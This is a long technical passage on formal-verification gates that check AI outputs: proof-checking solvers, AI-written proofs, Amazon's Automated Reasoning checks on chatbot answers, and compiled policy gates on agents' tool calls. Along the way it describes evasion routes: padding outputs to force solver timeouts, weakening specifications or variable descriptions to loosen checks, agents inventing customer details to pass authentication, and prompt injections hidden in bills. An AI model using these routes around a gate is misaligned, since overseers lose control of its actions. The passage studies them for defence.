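An operator can protect the gate by requiring a proof that a separate program can check. Sundance, a solver of about 13,600 lines, produces one with every "unsat". Requiring proofs leads to some false rejections. On 4,086 queries from Verus projects, Sundance solved 86.7% within 10 seconds and 90.2% within 60. Z3, when it also had to produce proofs, solved 82.7% within 10 seconds and 97.7% within 60. Without that requirement, Z3 solves nearly all of them, though the comparison favours Z3 because developers had already used it to verify these projects. An operator who plans to retry many times has good reason to accept the extra false rejections.

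### What to do with "unknown"

Some outputs remain unresolved after retries, and the operator has to decide in advance what happens to them. Blocking them preserves the guarantee, and the eBPF verifier blocks programs that exceed its limit. Human review also preserves the guarantee if the reviewer can establish that the output complies, but reviewers soon run out of time.

Releasing outputs when the solver times out is worse than the share of timeouts suggests, because those outputs are not a random sample. If irrelevant facts can make a solver time out, someone could get a forbidden output through by padding it with complications. An AI system that can retry after each rejection might find the same trick without anyone intending it. If the gate blocks outputs on timeout instead, padding an output can only get it blocked.

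Amazon's analysis of access policies shows how hard the decision is at scale. The talk abstract *Zelkova*, from Amazon Web Services, describes a system that answers questions such as whether a stranger can reach a given resource. The system translates the customer's policy and the question into an SMT query and sends it to a portfolio of solvers. It had grown to more than a billion queries a day, a figure also used in the title of Neha Rungta's 2022 conference paper, *A Billion SMT Queries a Day*. *Cazamariposas*, by Zhou and colleagues, reports that Amazon has complained of a "lack of monotonicity and stability in runtimes". If only one query in a million went unanswered, Amazon would have about 1,000 unanswered queries a day, too many for people to examine carefully.

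The abstract doesn't specify whether Amazon's services warn the customer by default when every solver fails to answer a query. To check whether strangers can reach a resource, the solver looks for a stranger's request that the policy would allow. If a service warns customers only when the solver finds such a request, it would give no warning on "unknown", and many customers would assume that the resource is private. If the service instead clears a resource only on "unsat", it would alarm some customers whose resources are private.

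A separate verdict avoids both mistakes if whoever receives it acts on it. Amazon's checks on chatbot answers have such a verdict, called "too complex". One gate on AI agents' tool calls instead accepts by default after three tries.

### Proofs written by AI

The better remedy is to have fewer unknowns. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) proposed that people write the specification while an AI system writes both the program and its proof. The AI does not have to be trustworthy, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a proof checker can be as short as 350 lines of Python.

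Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Tegmark and colleagues (2025) later measured how well this works in *A benchmark for vericoding*. They gave nine language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. Each model usually had five attempts per task and saw the checker's error messages after a failure.

| Language | Best single model | At least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
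| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The right-hand column is a fair measure for a gate because running nine models and keeping any valid proof is another safe way to retry. On an older, easier test, in which the model only restores missing hints to a Dafny program, the best single result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89%.

Those models are now more than a year old. In late 2025 Harmonic, a company that develops AI for mathematics, claimed 96.8% on VERINA, a code verification benchmark, according to the references of *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026). The nine models together had solved 25.4% of the Lean tasks that Bursuc and colleagues took from VERINA. The 96.8% is Harmonic's own figure, and the conditions may have differed a good deal. Recent models still struggle with hard problems. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified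 but Vacuous*, built a system on Claude Opus 4.7 that writes the specification, program and proof. It succeeded in 7.79% of its attempts on 687 programming contest problems.

Better proofs reduce the pressure to relax the time limit. In the first section's invented example, the gate blocked 200 compliant outputs after 60 seconds. If an AI supplied the missing proof steps for 150 of them, only the owners of the other 50 would still have reason to complain, and the gate would still block all 100 violating outputs.

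A stronger prover does not fix a wrong specification. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small sample of successful solutions, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that a model had translated badly from another language. The models sometimes gave trivial solutions to the weak specifications. The proofs were valid, and a stronger prover would have found them sooner.

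Vempaty and colleagues found a more extreme case when they reproduced another group's method. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs the method generated for a set of simple Python tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, a statement of what the result must satisfy. For those programs, Dafny had checked little more than that they were well formed and would finish, though the acceptance rate alone would suggest a nearly perfect gate. The method's prompt never asked for postconditions, so the researchers blame the way people report such results.

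Their own system always ties the proof to a written specification, but 11% to 15% of its verified programs failed hidden tests. Faulty tests or tools could explain some of these failures, but a weak specification can easily cause one. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only a non-negative result. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets this specification.

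A specification can also omit requirements that nobody thought to state, such as limits on time and memory. *AxDafny* (2026) reports that its system verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty contest problems. When the researchers converted these programs to Python and ran them on the contest's tests, 44 were too slow, two used too much memory and six passed.

Overly strict specifications cause false rejections that no prover can remove. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* describes a search function that must return a position between two given ones. No result can satisfy this reasonable-looking requirement when the two positions are adjacent. Because no correct program exists for that case, someone has to change the specification; a longer time limit or a better AI would only increase the resources used before verification fails.

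Letting the AI change the specification would be risky, because weakening a specification is often the easiest way to get a proof. Bursuc and colleagues therefore prevented their models from editing it. *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026) trains a model to repair failed Verus proofs and likewise rejects any repair that alters the program or the user's specification. People then have to find mistakes in the specification themselves, though a valid proof gives them no reason to look.

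## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks on chatbot answers

Companies usually write their policies on refunds, loans or parental leave in ordinary English, and their chatbots answer customers in English too. A solver can compare an answer with a policy only after both are translated into logic. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that does this, called Automated Reasoning checks, and made it generally available in August 2025. The refused mortgage example in the first section came from this service.

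An, Bayless and colleagues give the most detailed account in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Nearly all of them work at AWS, so the figures below are the company's own.

### From a policy document to rules

The customer uploads a policy, and the service splits it into short passages. For each passage, a language model declares variables for the things mentioned and writes rules that connect them. If a rule is malformed, the service sends the error back to the model so it can fix the rule. The service then combines the rules from all the passages into one set and merges variables whose descriptions are very similar. It produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from a 274-page document.

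The rules can use numbers, true-or-false values and fixed lists of options. They cannot include statements about "every" item, which often cause a solver to search for a long time without result. An and colleagues left these statements out because policies written for people rarely need them.

The running example is a park's price list. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, but anyone who uses a discount pays a $10 processing fee. Visitors may cover up to half the fee with credits. Each credit is worth $1 and costs 60 cents, and they come in packs of five. Using credits caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to the "final expense".

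Before using the rules, the customer can read them as logic or as simple English sentences built from templates, use an automatic tool to look for contradictions, and run test questions. These steps are all optional.

### Three translations and seven verdicts

Suppose a senior asks whether she can visit in the low season with $35.40, and the chatbot says no. Three language models separately translate this exchange into premises (she is a senior, it is low season, she has $35.40) and a claim (she cannot enter). A solver then tests whether the translations mean the same thing. The confidence in a translation is the share of the three translations that logically imply it. By default, the service reaches a verdict only if all three agree, as they do here.

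The solver then checks the claim against the rules. Without credits, the visitor pays

(37.50 × 0.60 + 10) × 1.10 = $35.75,

which is 35 cents too much. With 15 credits her discount falls to 25%, so the fee before tax rises to 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125. She covers $15 of this with credits that cost her $9, and the remaining $23.125 in cash. Her total is

(9 + 23.125) × 1.10 ≈ $35.34,

so she can get in. The chatbot's "no" is consistent with the rules, since she might not use credits, but it does not follow from them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the "no" to be correct because they assumed that credits would cost her more.

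The result depends on how the service interpreted the line about tax, although the solver's reasoning would be valid either way. If the park taxed the full $38.125 instead of what the visitor spends, the route with credits would cost about $35.94 and the chatbot's answer would be right.

AWS gives developers advice on each verdict in AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* and AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*:

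| Verdict | Meaning | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the rules and premises | Serve the answer |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts them | Rewrite the answer, and block it if rewriting keeps failing |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | Rewrite it, ask the user for the missing facts, or serve it with a caveat |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules or each other | Ask the user to clarify, and check the policy |
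| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree | Ask the user to clarify |
| Too complex | The text or the logic exceeds the service's limits | Split it up, or send a fallback message |
| No translations | The policy has no variables for what the text says | Serve the answer unchecked, or use another filter |

The service tests for "impossible" before "valid". Anything follows from a contradiction, so if it tested for "valid" first, a policy with two conflicting rules could make every answer provable, as in the first section's Dafny example.

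### How often the checks were right

An and colleagues built their main test from ConditionalQA, a collection of document-based questions whose right answers often depend on conditions. They used 377 valid answers and 186 that were not valid. They made most of the 186 by removing a condition from a valid answer, reversing it or combining it with its opposite. They ran each of the 563 cases three times, which gave 1,689 decisions, 1,131 of them on valid answers. Nobody had corrected the rules by hand.

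For comparison, language models judged the same answers by reading the documents. The judges in this table used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The error rate among approvals can be calculated from the other counts.

| Method | False acceptances (of 558) | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | Approvals that were wrong | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks, all three translations agree | 10 | 169 (14.9%) | 5.6% | 99.4% |
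| Checks, two of three agree | 14 | 191 (16.9%) | 6.8% | 99.2% |
| Checks, no redundant translation | 27 | 317 (28.0%) | 7.8% | 98.4% |
| Three judges, all agree | 30 | 366 (32.4%) | 7.6% | 98.2% |
| Three judges, two agree | 35 | 410 (36.3%) | 7.9% | 97.9% |
| One judge | 35 | 400 (35.4%) | 8.0% | 97.9% |
| One judge, extended reasoning | 49 | 622 (55.0%) | 7.3% | 97.1% |

In their strictest setting, the checks made the fewest false acceptances in the table but did not approve 85% of the valid answers (962). An and colleagues do not count these as failures, because an application can rewrite the answer or pass the customer to a human agent. They argue that in banking or healthcare a false acceptance does far more harm than a missed approval.

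LINC, an earlier system that also translates text into logic, was the only other method tested that met the 99% soundness target. It made one false acceptance, but it approved just 6.6% of valid answers and gave no verdict in 696 cases. At the other extreme, SelfCheckGPT approved 86.3% of valid answers but made 118 false acceptances.

"Soundness" has an unusual meaning here. In the logical sense used so far, one false acceptance makes a gate unsound. An and colleagues define soundness as

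1 − (false acceptances ÷ all decisions).

Only false acceptances lower the score, so ten in 1,689 decisions give 99.4%, and a gate that rejected everything would score 100%. The researchers acknowledge that their measure "rewards abstention" and also report the share of valid answers approved.

They chose to measure how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval after customers who run chatbots at scale said they wanted to know this. Someone reading an approved answer would instead want to know how often approved answers are wrong. By that measure, the strictest setting is only modestly better than the judge with extended reasoning, at 5.6% against 7.3%. The judge made nearly five times as many false acceptances, but it also approved almost four times as many valid answers.

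Both measures depend on the mix of answers, and a third of the answers in this test were wrong. If 5% of a chatbot's answers were wrong and the checks erred at the same rates, about 0.6% of approvals would be mistaken. A gate that approved everything would have a soundness score of 67% on this test, but more than 99% on a chatbot that was wrong less than 1% of the time. A score of 99% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the chatbot is wrong.

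The launch post, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), does not describe a test behind the figure in its title. AWS still advertised up to 99% accuracy in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). Accuracy normally means the share of all verdicts that are correct, which was 42.4% on the ConditionalQA test in the strictest setting. The 99% may come from an easier test or from carefully corrected policies. Accuracy is a poor measure of a gate built to avoid false acceptances, but a customer who reads "99%" would hardly expect the gate to approve only one in six valid answers.

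An and colleagues also gave three judges the extracted rules instead of the original document. This panel approved 24.7% of valid answers and wrongly accepted 3.5% of the others, compared with 28.0% and 4.8% for the checks with no redundant translation. On this test, the solver added little to what language models could do with the same rules, and much of the caution seems to come from the rules themselves. A solver helps more in calculations with several interacting conditions, as in the park example.

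The test's wrong answers came from mechanical edits, and real chatbots may make subtler mistakes. The models are also about a year old, and newer ones may well be better at translating and judging.

### A threshold in the translator

The solver has no threshold to lower, but customers can set the confidence required just before it, anywhere from 0 to 1. With three translators, only three scores are possible, so any setting above two thirds requires all three to agree, and a setting of 0.5 requires two. In its launch post, AWS listed this setting among the features added since the preview and said it gave customers "more control over validation strictness".

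Requiring two translations to agree instead of three led to 22 more approvals of valid answers and four more false acceptances. Dropping redundant translation added another 126 valid approvals and 13 false acceptances. An operator who loosens a refusal classifier faces the same kind of trade-off, but with Amazon's checks the solver's reasoning stays sound at every setting. A lower threshold only means the operator accepts weaker evidence that the claim the solver proved matches what the chatbot said.

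The history of refusal classifiers is therefore most relevant here. If users complain that the checks keep flagging correct answers as ambiguous, an operator can lower the threshold and see fewer flags the same day. Anthropic announced its updates, which applied to everyone who used its models. Amazon's customers each set the threshold for their own application, and a bank that lowers it from three translations to two has no obvious reason to tell anyone.

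AWS advises customers who see too many ambiguous verdicts to improve their variable descriptions instead of lowering the threshold. For example, a variable described as "How long the employee has worked" may confuse the translators when someone writes "2 years". A better description tells them to count complete months and convert years to months. AWS's advice on reducing costs, in *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, includes choosing a threshold that balances accuracy with processing requirements.

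Better descriptions can reduce both kinds of error, as retraining a classifier can. But editing a description can also make the gate more lenient without changing any rule. Suppose a company gives parental leave only to full-time employees with more than 12 months' service. An employee writes that she has worked there for 18 months, and the chatbot tells her she qualifies. The verdict should be "satisfiable", because she hasn't said whether she works full-time. If someone changes the description of the full-time variable to "true unless the employee says otherwise", the translators will add full-time work to the premises. The verdict then becomes "valid", and an auditor who compared only the old and new rules would miss the change.

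Agreement between translators also doesn't guarantee a correct translation. The solver's step is sound, so the 10 false acceptances in the strictest setting must have come from elsewhere, such as a wrong rule or a mistake that all three translators shared. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026), working at AWS, had Claude Opus 4.6 generate several formal versions of each of 64 requirements for cloud systems. For 44 requirements, all the versions were equivalent. For the other 20, the researchers deployed test configurations to find out what each requirement allowed. In five of the 20, the most common version would have let a violation through.

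One requirement says that all methods of a programming interface must have logging enabled. Four of the 10 candidates, the largest group, meant "if there are any methods, they must have logging". Another three also required at least one method to exist. An interface with no methods passes under the first version, but AWS treats it as a violation.

Acar and Goldweber propose a search biased towards caution. A solver arranges the candidates from strictest to loosest. The search starts with the strictest, and before each step to a looser one, a language model checks whether the extra cases would still satisfy the requirement. If the model wrongly rejects them, the search stops early and the gate is stricter than necessary. A false acceptance can occur only if the model wrongly approves them. The method chose a safe version in all 20 disputed cases. On a further 152 requirements, the researchers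 confirmed three unsafe choices and may have missed others, because they inspected only the cases a language model flagged.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett present another test in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. They translate a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again, then use a formal tool to compare the two formulas. They describe a match as evidence of a faithful translation, but a mistake that survives the round trip would also produce a match.

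### Correcting the rules by hand

Translation errors in the policy do more lasting damage than errors in a single answer because they affect every later check. To study this, An and colleagues had the service extract rules from Ryanair's refund policy, then spent several person-hours correcting a copy. They tested the original and corrected rules on 62 statements and answers, 44 of them valid.

| Rules | Valid answers approved (of 44) | False acceptances (of 18) |
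|---|---|---|
| As extracted | 11 | 2 |
| Corrected by hand | 20 | 0 |

Both kinds of error fell together, but the sample is small. A gate that approved 15% of bad answers would still have about a 5% chance of approving none out of 18. The researchers had also used some of the tests while correcting the rules, and held out only about a third.

One correction concerned passengers who had been denied boarding. The policy first says that customers get no refund if the flight operated and they didn't travel, but later lists exceptions, including denied boarding. The service had turned the first statement into a rule without exceptions, so it returned "impossible" when a chatbot correctly told a passenger she could have a refund, and identified the two conflicting rules. Adding the exception weakens the first rule but is clearly a repair. Someone who looked only at the formulas would see that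 the specification now permits more refunds, but would need the original policy to tell that the change was correct.

Other problems were in the policy itself, which offers a refund when a flight is delayed by at least five hours but leaves unclear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim one. A translator can't settle that, so the airline has to choose a reading, which then becomes part of the specification.

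The service helps customers find such problems by scoring how much of the document the rules cover and how faithfully they represent it. AWS links each rule to the document sentences it came from so that people without training in logic can check the rule.

### Rewriting rejected answers

An application can also send a rejected answer back to the chatbot with the solver's explanation. In the park example, the feedback would include the scenario in which credits make the visit affordable. The chatbot then writes a new answer, and the service checks it again.

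An and colleagues tried this with policies from six businesses, after people had corrected the rules. The share of valid verdicts rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. Success depended heavily on the first verdict:

| First verdict | Became "valid" within five rounds |
|---|---|
| Invalid | 83.3% |
| Satisfiable | 68.8% |
| No translations | 40.0% |
| Translation ambiguous | 24.6% |
| Impossible | 0% |

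Rewriting an answer works best when the problem is in the answer. Adding a missing condition, such as "if you use credits", is often enough to fix a "satisfiable" answer. When the policy lacks a variable or contains conflicting rules, rewriting the answer rarely helps, and someone has to correct the policy.

Progress was much slower on ConditionalQA, where nobody had corrected the rules. The share of valid verdicts rose from 10.5% to 19.2% after three rounds and 23.6% after ten. With a single language model as the judge, it rose from 42.0% to 94.6% after one round. Much of the difference was probably due to the judge's leniency. The test included 14 questions that the documents could not answer. By the end, the single judge had approved answers to all 14, a panel of three judges to nine, and the checks to one.

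Even so, rewriting an answer is riskier than rerunning a solver on the same claim, because each round produces a new answer and new translations that may be wrong. In the main test, the checks accepted 1.8% of answers that were not valid. If each rewrite of a bad answer had that chance of passing, independently of the others, about 9% of bad answers would pass within five rounds. The real figure could be lower, because many rewrites correct the answer, or higher, if the chatbot learns to phrase answers in ways the translators mistranslate.

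An and colleagues also had language models review the answers that the checks approved after ten rounds. Their figures imply that a panel of three judges rejected about 43% of these answers and a more lenient judge about 26%. These rejections are not evidence that the approved answers were wrong, because the same two methods had rejected 68% and 29% of valid answers in the main test.

Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. An answer that needs five rewrites goes through six checks, which take 30 to 90 seconds, plus the time the chatbot spends writing. Few customers will wait that long, so operators have a strong reason to stop after one or two rounds.

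### After the checks say no

The service runs only in detect mode, AWS's version of advisory mode, so it never blocks an answer itself. AWS contrasts the checks with its content filters, which block or allow content, and says the checks' main advantage is that they explain each verdict.

AWS's instructions to developers allow unproved answers through in several ways, the first of which is accidental. On two of the three interfaces the instructions cover, the developer must mark the text to be checked. If the marks are missing, the service skips the check and the request succeeds without an error, so a developer can exempt a whole application by mistake. The only sign is a usage counter that reads zero. AWS warns that a misconfigured request "can silently go unvalidated" and recommends the third interface, which checks everything it receives.

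Off-topic answers are exempt by design. If the policy has no variables for anything in the answer, AWS suggests serving it without this check or using another filter. That is sensible for a question about the weather, but a relevant answer gets the same verdict if the policy's author forgot to include its subject.

Answers can also be partly exempt from checking, because a "valid" verdict covers only what the service managed to translate. AWS gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the service may find the statement valid. It will probably list the fake note as untranslated, and AWS tells developers to treat such text as a warning. But AWS's sample code for combining several findings picks the worst one, and it ranks "no translations" as better than "valid". An answer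 with one proved claim and three untranslated ones is therefore labeled "valid", and an application that uses only the combined result will serve it.

If an answer keeps failing the checks, AWS recommends a limit of two to five rewrites, after which the application can return either a default message or the best answer with a warning. The flow chart for this process shows only the second option. Elsewhere AWS tells developers not to serve an "invalid" answer, but a developer who copied the flow chart could serve one that the solver had refuted.

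With the six businesses' policies, 54% of answers were still not valid after three rounds. Serving those answers with a warning would make the proved share 46%. Blocking them would keep it at 100% but leave more than half of the questions unanswered. Few companies would accept that from a customer service chatbot, so advisory mode was probably the only practical choice for a gate with so many false rejections.

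AWS advises customers to log each question and answer, the verdict, the policy version and what the application did next. The policy versions that customers deploy cannot change afterwards. A company that kept these records could reconstruct what happened and calculate its proved share. It could also run last year's answers against this year's rules, or the reverse, which would reveal a weakened specification. Customers decide whether to do this, and they don't have to show anyone else the results.

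### Changes since August 2025

These gaps come from the product's design and are not evidence that AWS loosened the checks in response to complaints. AWS introduced the adjustable threshold when the product became generally available, and did not say whether customers had asked for it during the preview. An early copy of AWS's documentation, *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, already describes the threshold and the same seven verdicts.

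AWS has not announced a lower default threshold since then. Its main updates have made it easier to write better rules. In November 2025 the service began generating test questions from a customer's documents, according to AWS News Feed (2025). On 23 June 2026 AWS added two automated ways to refine a policy, one of which uses tests the customer has written in ordinary language (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026).

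The June update could change specifications more than the threshold would. Bursuc and colleagues barred their models from editing the specification, but this tool is designed to edit it, and the company's tests are the main protection against a bad edit. If the company writes tests only for correct answers that the checks failed to approve, a refinement that approves too much will still pass all of them. The company also needs tests for answers that must stay rejected, but its customers' complaints are less likely to identify those.

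## Written policies compiled into gates on agents' tool calls

Amazon's service has to translate every chatbot answer into logic before checking it. An AI agent's actions don't need this step, because an agent acts by calling tools, which are functions with named inputs. To cancel a flight, for example, it calls `cancel_reservation` with a reservation number. The company's policy still has to be translated from English into rules, but only once per version, and a program can then check every call against them.

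Without a gate, a company puts the policy in the agent's prompt and relies on the agent to follow it. This is risky when the tools accept any well-formed call. An airline's tool, for example, may cancel a non-refundable booking without reporting an error. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied an agent on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. In 78% of the agent's failures, the final records were wrong but no tool had reported an error.

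### How NOMOS turns a policy into rules

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that uses a language model only to propose rules for each clause of the policy. Ordinary code does the rest. Each rule contains a condition, a list of the tools it guards, and the policy sentence it came from. A prohibition blocks a call while its condition holds, and a precondition blocks a call until its condition holds. For example, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a prohibition on `update_reservation_flights` when the reservation is in basic economy.

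The language model can choose conditions only from a list people prepared in advance. The list has 34 conditions for three kinds of customer service, each with a short program that evaluates it. Every check therefore returns yes or no, in about three microseconds on average. The gate needs no prover and never returns "unknown", so its operator has no time limit to raise. The tradeoff, as with Amazon's Cedar language, is that the rules are limited in what they can express. A false rejection can come only from a wrong rule or from the facts the rule reads.

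The gate takes those facts from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's own claims. An agent tricked into believing "the user has approved this transfer" therefore can't get the transfer through by saying so. If a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call but a prohibition allows it. Because a prohibition can allow a call that hasn't been shown to comply, the compiler uses preconditions where it can for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

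### A rule that made itself impossible to satisfy

The retail policy requires agents to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation by finding the customer's ID from an email address or from a name and zip code. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. The rule also blocked the two lookup tools that the agent needed to authenticate anyone, so every tool would have stayed blocked for the whole conversation.

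The compiler found this mistake without interpreting the policy. A table lists the tools that can satisfy each condition. If T is the set of tools a rule guards and E is the set that can satisfy its condition, the compiler replaces T with

T′ = T \ E,

which is T without the tools in E. Here it removed the two lookup tools and left ten others guarded. It also logged the clause, the removed tools and the reason: "tool satisfies the condition it would be blocked by".

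Other checks look for similar faults. One rule would have required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight's status. Some conditions referred to an input that the guarded tool did not have, and others were conditions that no tool in that business could satisfy. The compiler repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline (37%) and 7 of 53 for the retailer (13%). After it merged duplicates and dropped candidates that too few of its five runs had proposed, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate test, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

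These checks were still needed with a more capable language model. When a frontier model compiled the airline policy, it produced a rule that required authentication before any of the 14 tools could run, although the airline had no authentication tool.

The deadlock check examines one rule at a time, so it can miss a deadlock between two rules that each block the tool the other needs. Yu and colleagues wrote such a pair, and the gate loaded it without flagging the deadlock.

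### Violations with and without the gate

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench with a small open-weight model, Gemma 4 26B, as the agent. They measured violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, because checking against the compiled rules would miss any violation those rules failed to cover.

| | Changes made | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 353 | 234 | 66.3% |
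| Airline, with gate | 116 | 3 | 2.6% |
| Retail, no gate | 611 | 188 | 30.8% |
| Retail, with gate | 582 | 40 | 6.9% |

The airline agent made a third as many changes with the gate, which refused 226 attempts. The agent still completed slightly more tasks (47.6% compared with 39.2%), though that difference could be due to chance. In retail, the agent made almost as many changes with the gate as without it, and completed about as many tasks.

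Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 were of two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. The compiler proposed rules from only 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the retail policy's 12. The proved share would be 100% with or without the two missing clauses, as in the first section's example of a dropped clause.

### What a prover would add

According to Yu and colleagues, Google's VeriGuard generates code to enforce a policy and gives each function a formal contract, which states what must hold before the function runs and what it guarantees afterwards. A verifier for Python then tries to prove that the code meets the contract. If the proof fails, the system revises the code and tries again. All this happens before deployment, so a verifier that times out delays the new policy but doesn't hold up an agent's actions, such as issuing a customer's refund.

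The proof covers only the enforcement code. A language model still has to supply that code's inputs when the agent acts, and it can misread the situation, much as Amazon's translators can misread a chatbot's answer. A proof also wouldn't help if the contract said that no tool may run before authentication, because the verified code would block the tools needed to authenticate customers and lock them all out.

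*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and concludes that writing the specification is the field's bottleneck. Its main evidence is a test in which language models translated planning problems into PDDL, a formal planning language. GPT-4o's translations were well-formed 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time, and the best model trained for the task reached 34.2%. The reviewers rate their certainty in these figures as very low because they come from a single benchmark. GPT-4o is also an old model now, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current model would mistranslate a refund policy. But NOMOS has the same weakness, because its checks find rules that cannot work and miss rules that work but mean the wrong thing.

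Some clauses can't be translated exactly into code. A short program can check that a company keeps its logs for 24 months, but not that a disclosure is "adequate". In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four language models to tell these two kinds of condition apart. In a set of rules for a working AI agent, 24 conditions needed judgement, and the models wrongly called between 29% and 71% of them checkable. When all four agreed that a condition was checkable, they were right only 83% of the time. The sample is small and another language model supplied the reference answers, but the result suggests that voting across several runs, as NOMOS does, won't reliably catch this mistake.

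### What happens after a block

A blocked agent can try something else, which may be better or worse than giving up. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, ran 2,970 simulated customer service conversations with two small open-weight models. In two of their three designs, the model running the agent also reviewed each proposed action and could reject it. Because this reviewer was a language model rather than a prover, it could wrongly approve or reject actions.

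After three failed attempts in one turn, the system carried out the last proposal by default. This is the release-on-timeout rule from the first section, with a limit on attempts instead of seconds. This happened in only 28 conversations, and one of those succeeded, so stopping the agent instead would have lost at most one success.

Sah and colleagues summarise the success rate after a block as 21% in simpler tasks and near zero in complex retail ones. Their detailed results vary more, with rates of up to 26% for one type of rejection and higher rates based on very few cases. Most of the failures probably had little to do with blocking, since conversations without any rejection or tool error succeeded only 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for those with a rejection but no tool error.

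The study's best-known result is that the reviewer intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking the policy. Dantas and colleagues cite this as very uncertain evidence that enforcement reduces safe completion. But agents completed 0% to 2.6% of tasks safely without a reviewer and 0% to 5.3% with one, so the figures don't show a reduction. The clearer drawback was extra computation, since the designs with a reviewer processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

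In many of the violations, the agent invented customer details. When one customer declined to give identifying information, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345, and the tool accepted it. A fixed rule that treats any successful lookup as authentication would also have accepted these details. Sah and colleagues propose a stricter gate that would reject any identifier the agent had not obtained earlier in the conversation.

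Blocking worked better in the tests by Reddy and colleagues, who wrote four fixed gates for the airline by hand. With gpt-4o-mini as the agent, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many trials gave nearly the same gain. In one task, the customer lies to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Because the gates checked the booking records instead of relying on the customer's story, agents with them handled this correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so at most once.

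In another task, the agent failed all five trials. It kept running into the same rejection from a gate instead of finding a permitted plan. An agent blocked by a faulty rule, such as the one about authentication, would fail in much the same way, so a log of repeated blocks doesn't show whether the agent or the rule is at fault.

### Harmless tasks that look like attacks

How much a rule hinders an agent also depends on the agent's work. Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS on AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a bill might contain an instruction to send money to an attacker's account. AgentDojo has no written policies, so the researchers wrote a one-page policy for each of its four settings. The banking policy allows payments only to accounts that the customer has named or that already appear in the transaction history.

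| Setting | Successful attacks, no gate | Successful attacks, with gate | Harmless tasks completed, no gate | Harmless tasks completed, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace (email, files and calendar) | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The harmless tasks in this table are those the agent attempted with no attack present. The drop from 79.2% to 70.8% in banking is based on 16 tasks and could be due to chance, but the drop in Slack is far too large for that. People often ask a Slack agent to act on something it has yet to find, such as a link a colleague posted. A rule that accepts only targets the user has named treats that link the same as one planted by an attacker.

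The same problem occurs in banking when a customer asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number appears only in the bill. The gate refuses the payment, as the policy requires, but the customer would call this a false rejection.

### Faulty or merely inconvenient

Before deploying a set of rules, Yu and colleagues replay it over recorded conversations from an agent that had no gate. They count how many calls each rule would have blocked, using only conversations that ended in success. They flag any rule that would have blocked more than 90% of the calls to a tool for inspection.

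This caught a serious mistake in a development version for a telecoms company. The policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations (95.9%). The same condition also applied to the tool that resumes a phone line, where it was correct and blocked none of 44 tool calls. Deleting the whole rule would have removed this useful protection along with the mistake.

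Frequent blocking is only a reason to examine a rule more closely. One airline rule required a separate confirmation for each change to a booking and would have blocked 5 of 6 new bookings in successful conversations, correctly by the researchers' reading of the policy. The basic economy rule never reached the 90% line, but it was faulty because it blocked customers from changing cabin while keeping the same flights, which another clause of the policy allows.

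Yu and colleagues found this fault by asking a stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to review all 109 blocks that the airline and retail rules would have made in successful conversations. The reviewer had the full policy and considered 57 of the blocked calls permissible:

- In 48 cases, the dispute was whether one "yes" from the customer covers several changes that the agent has announced together.
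- In six cases, the conversation showed that the gate was right.
- In three cases, all about cabin changes, the reviewer was right and the rule was faulty.

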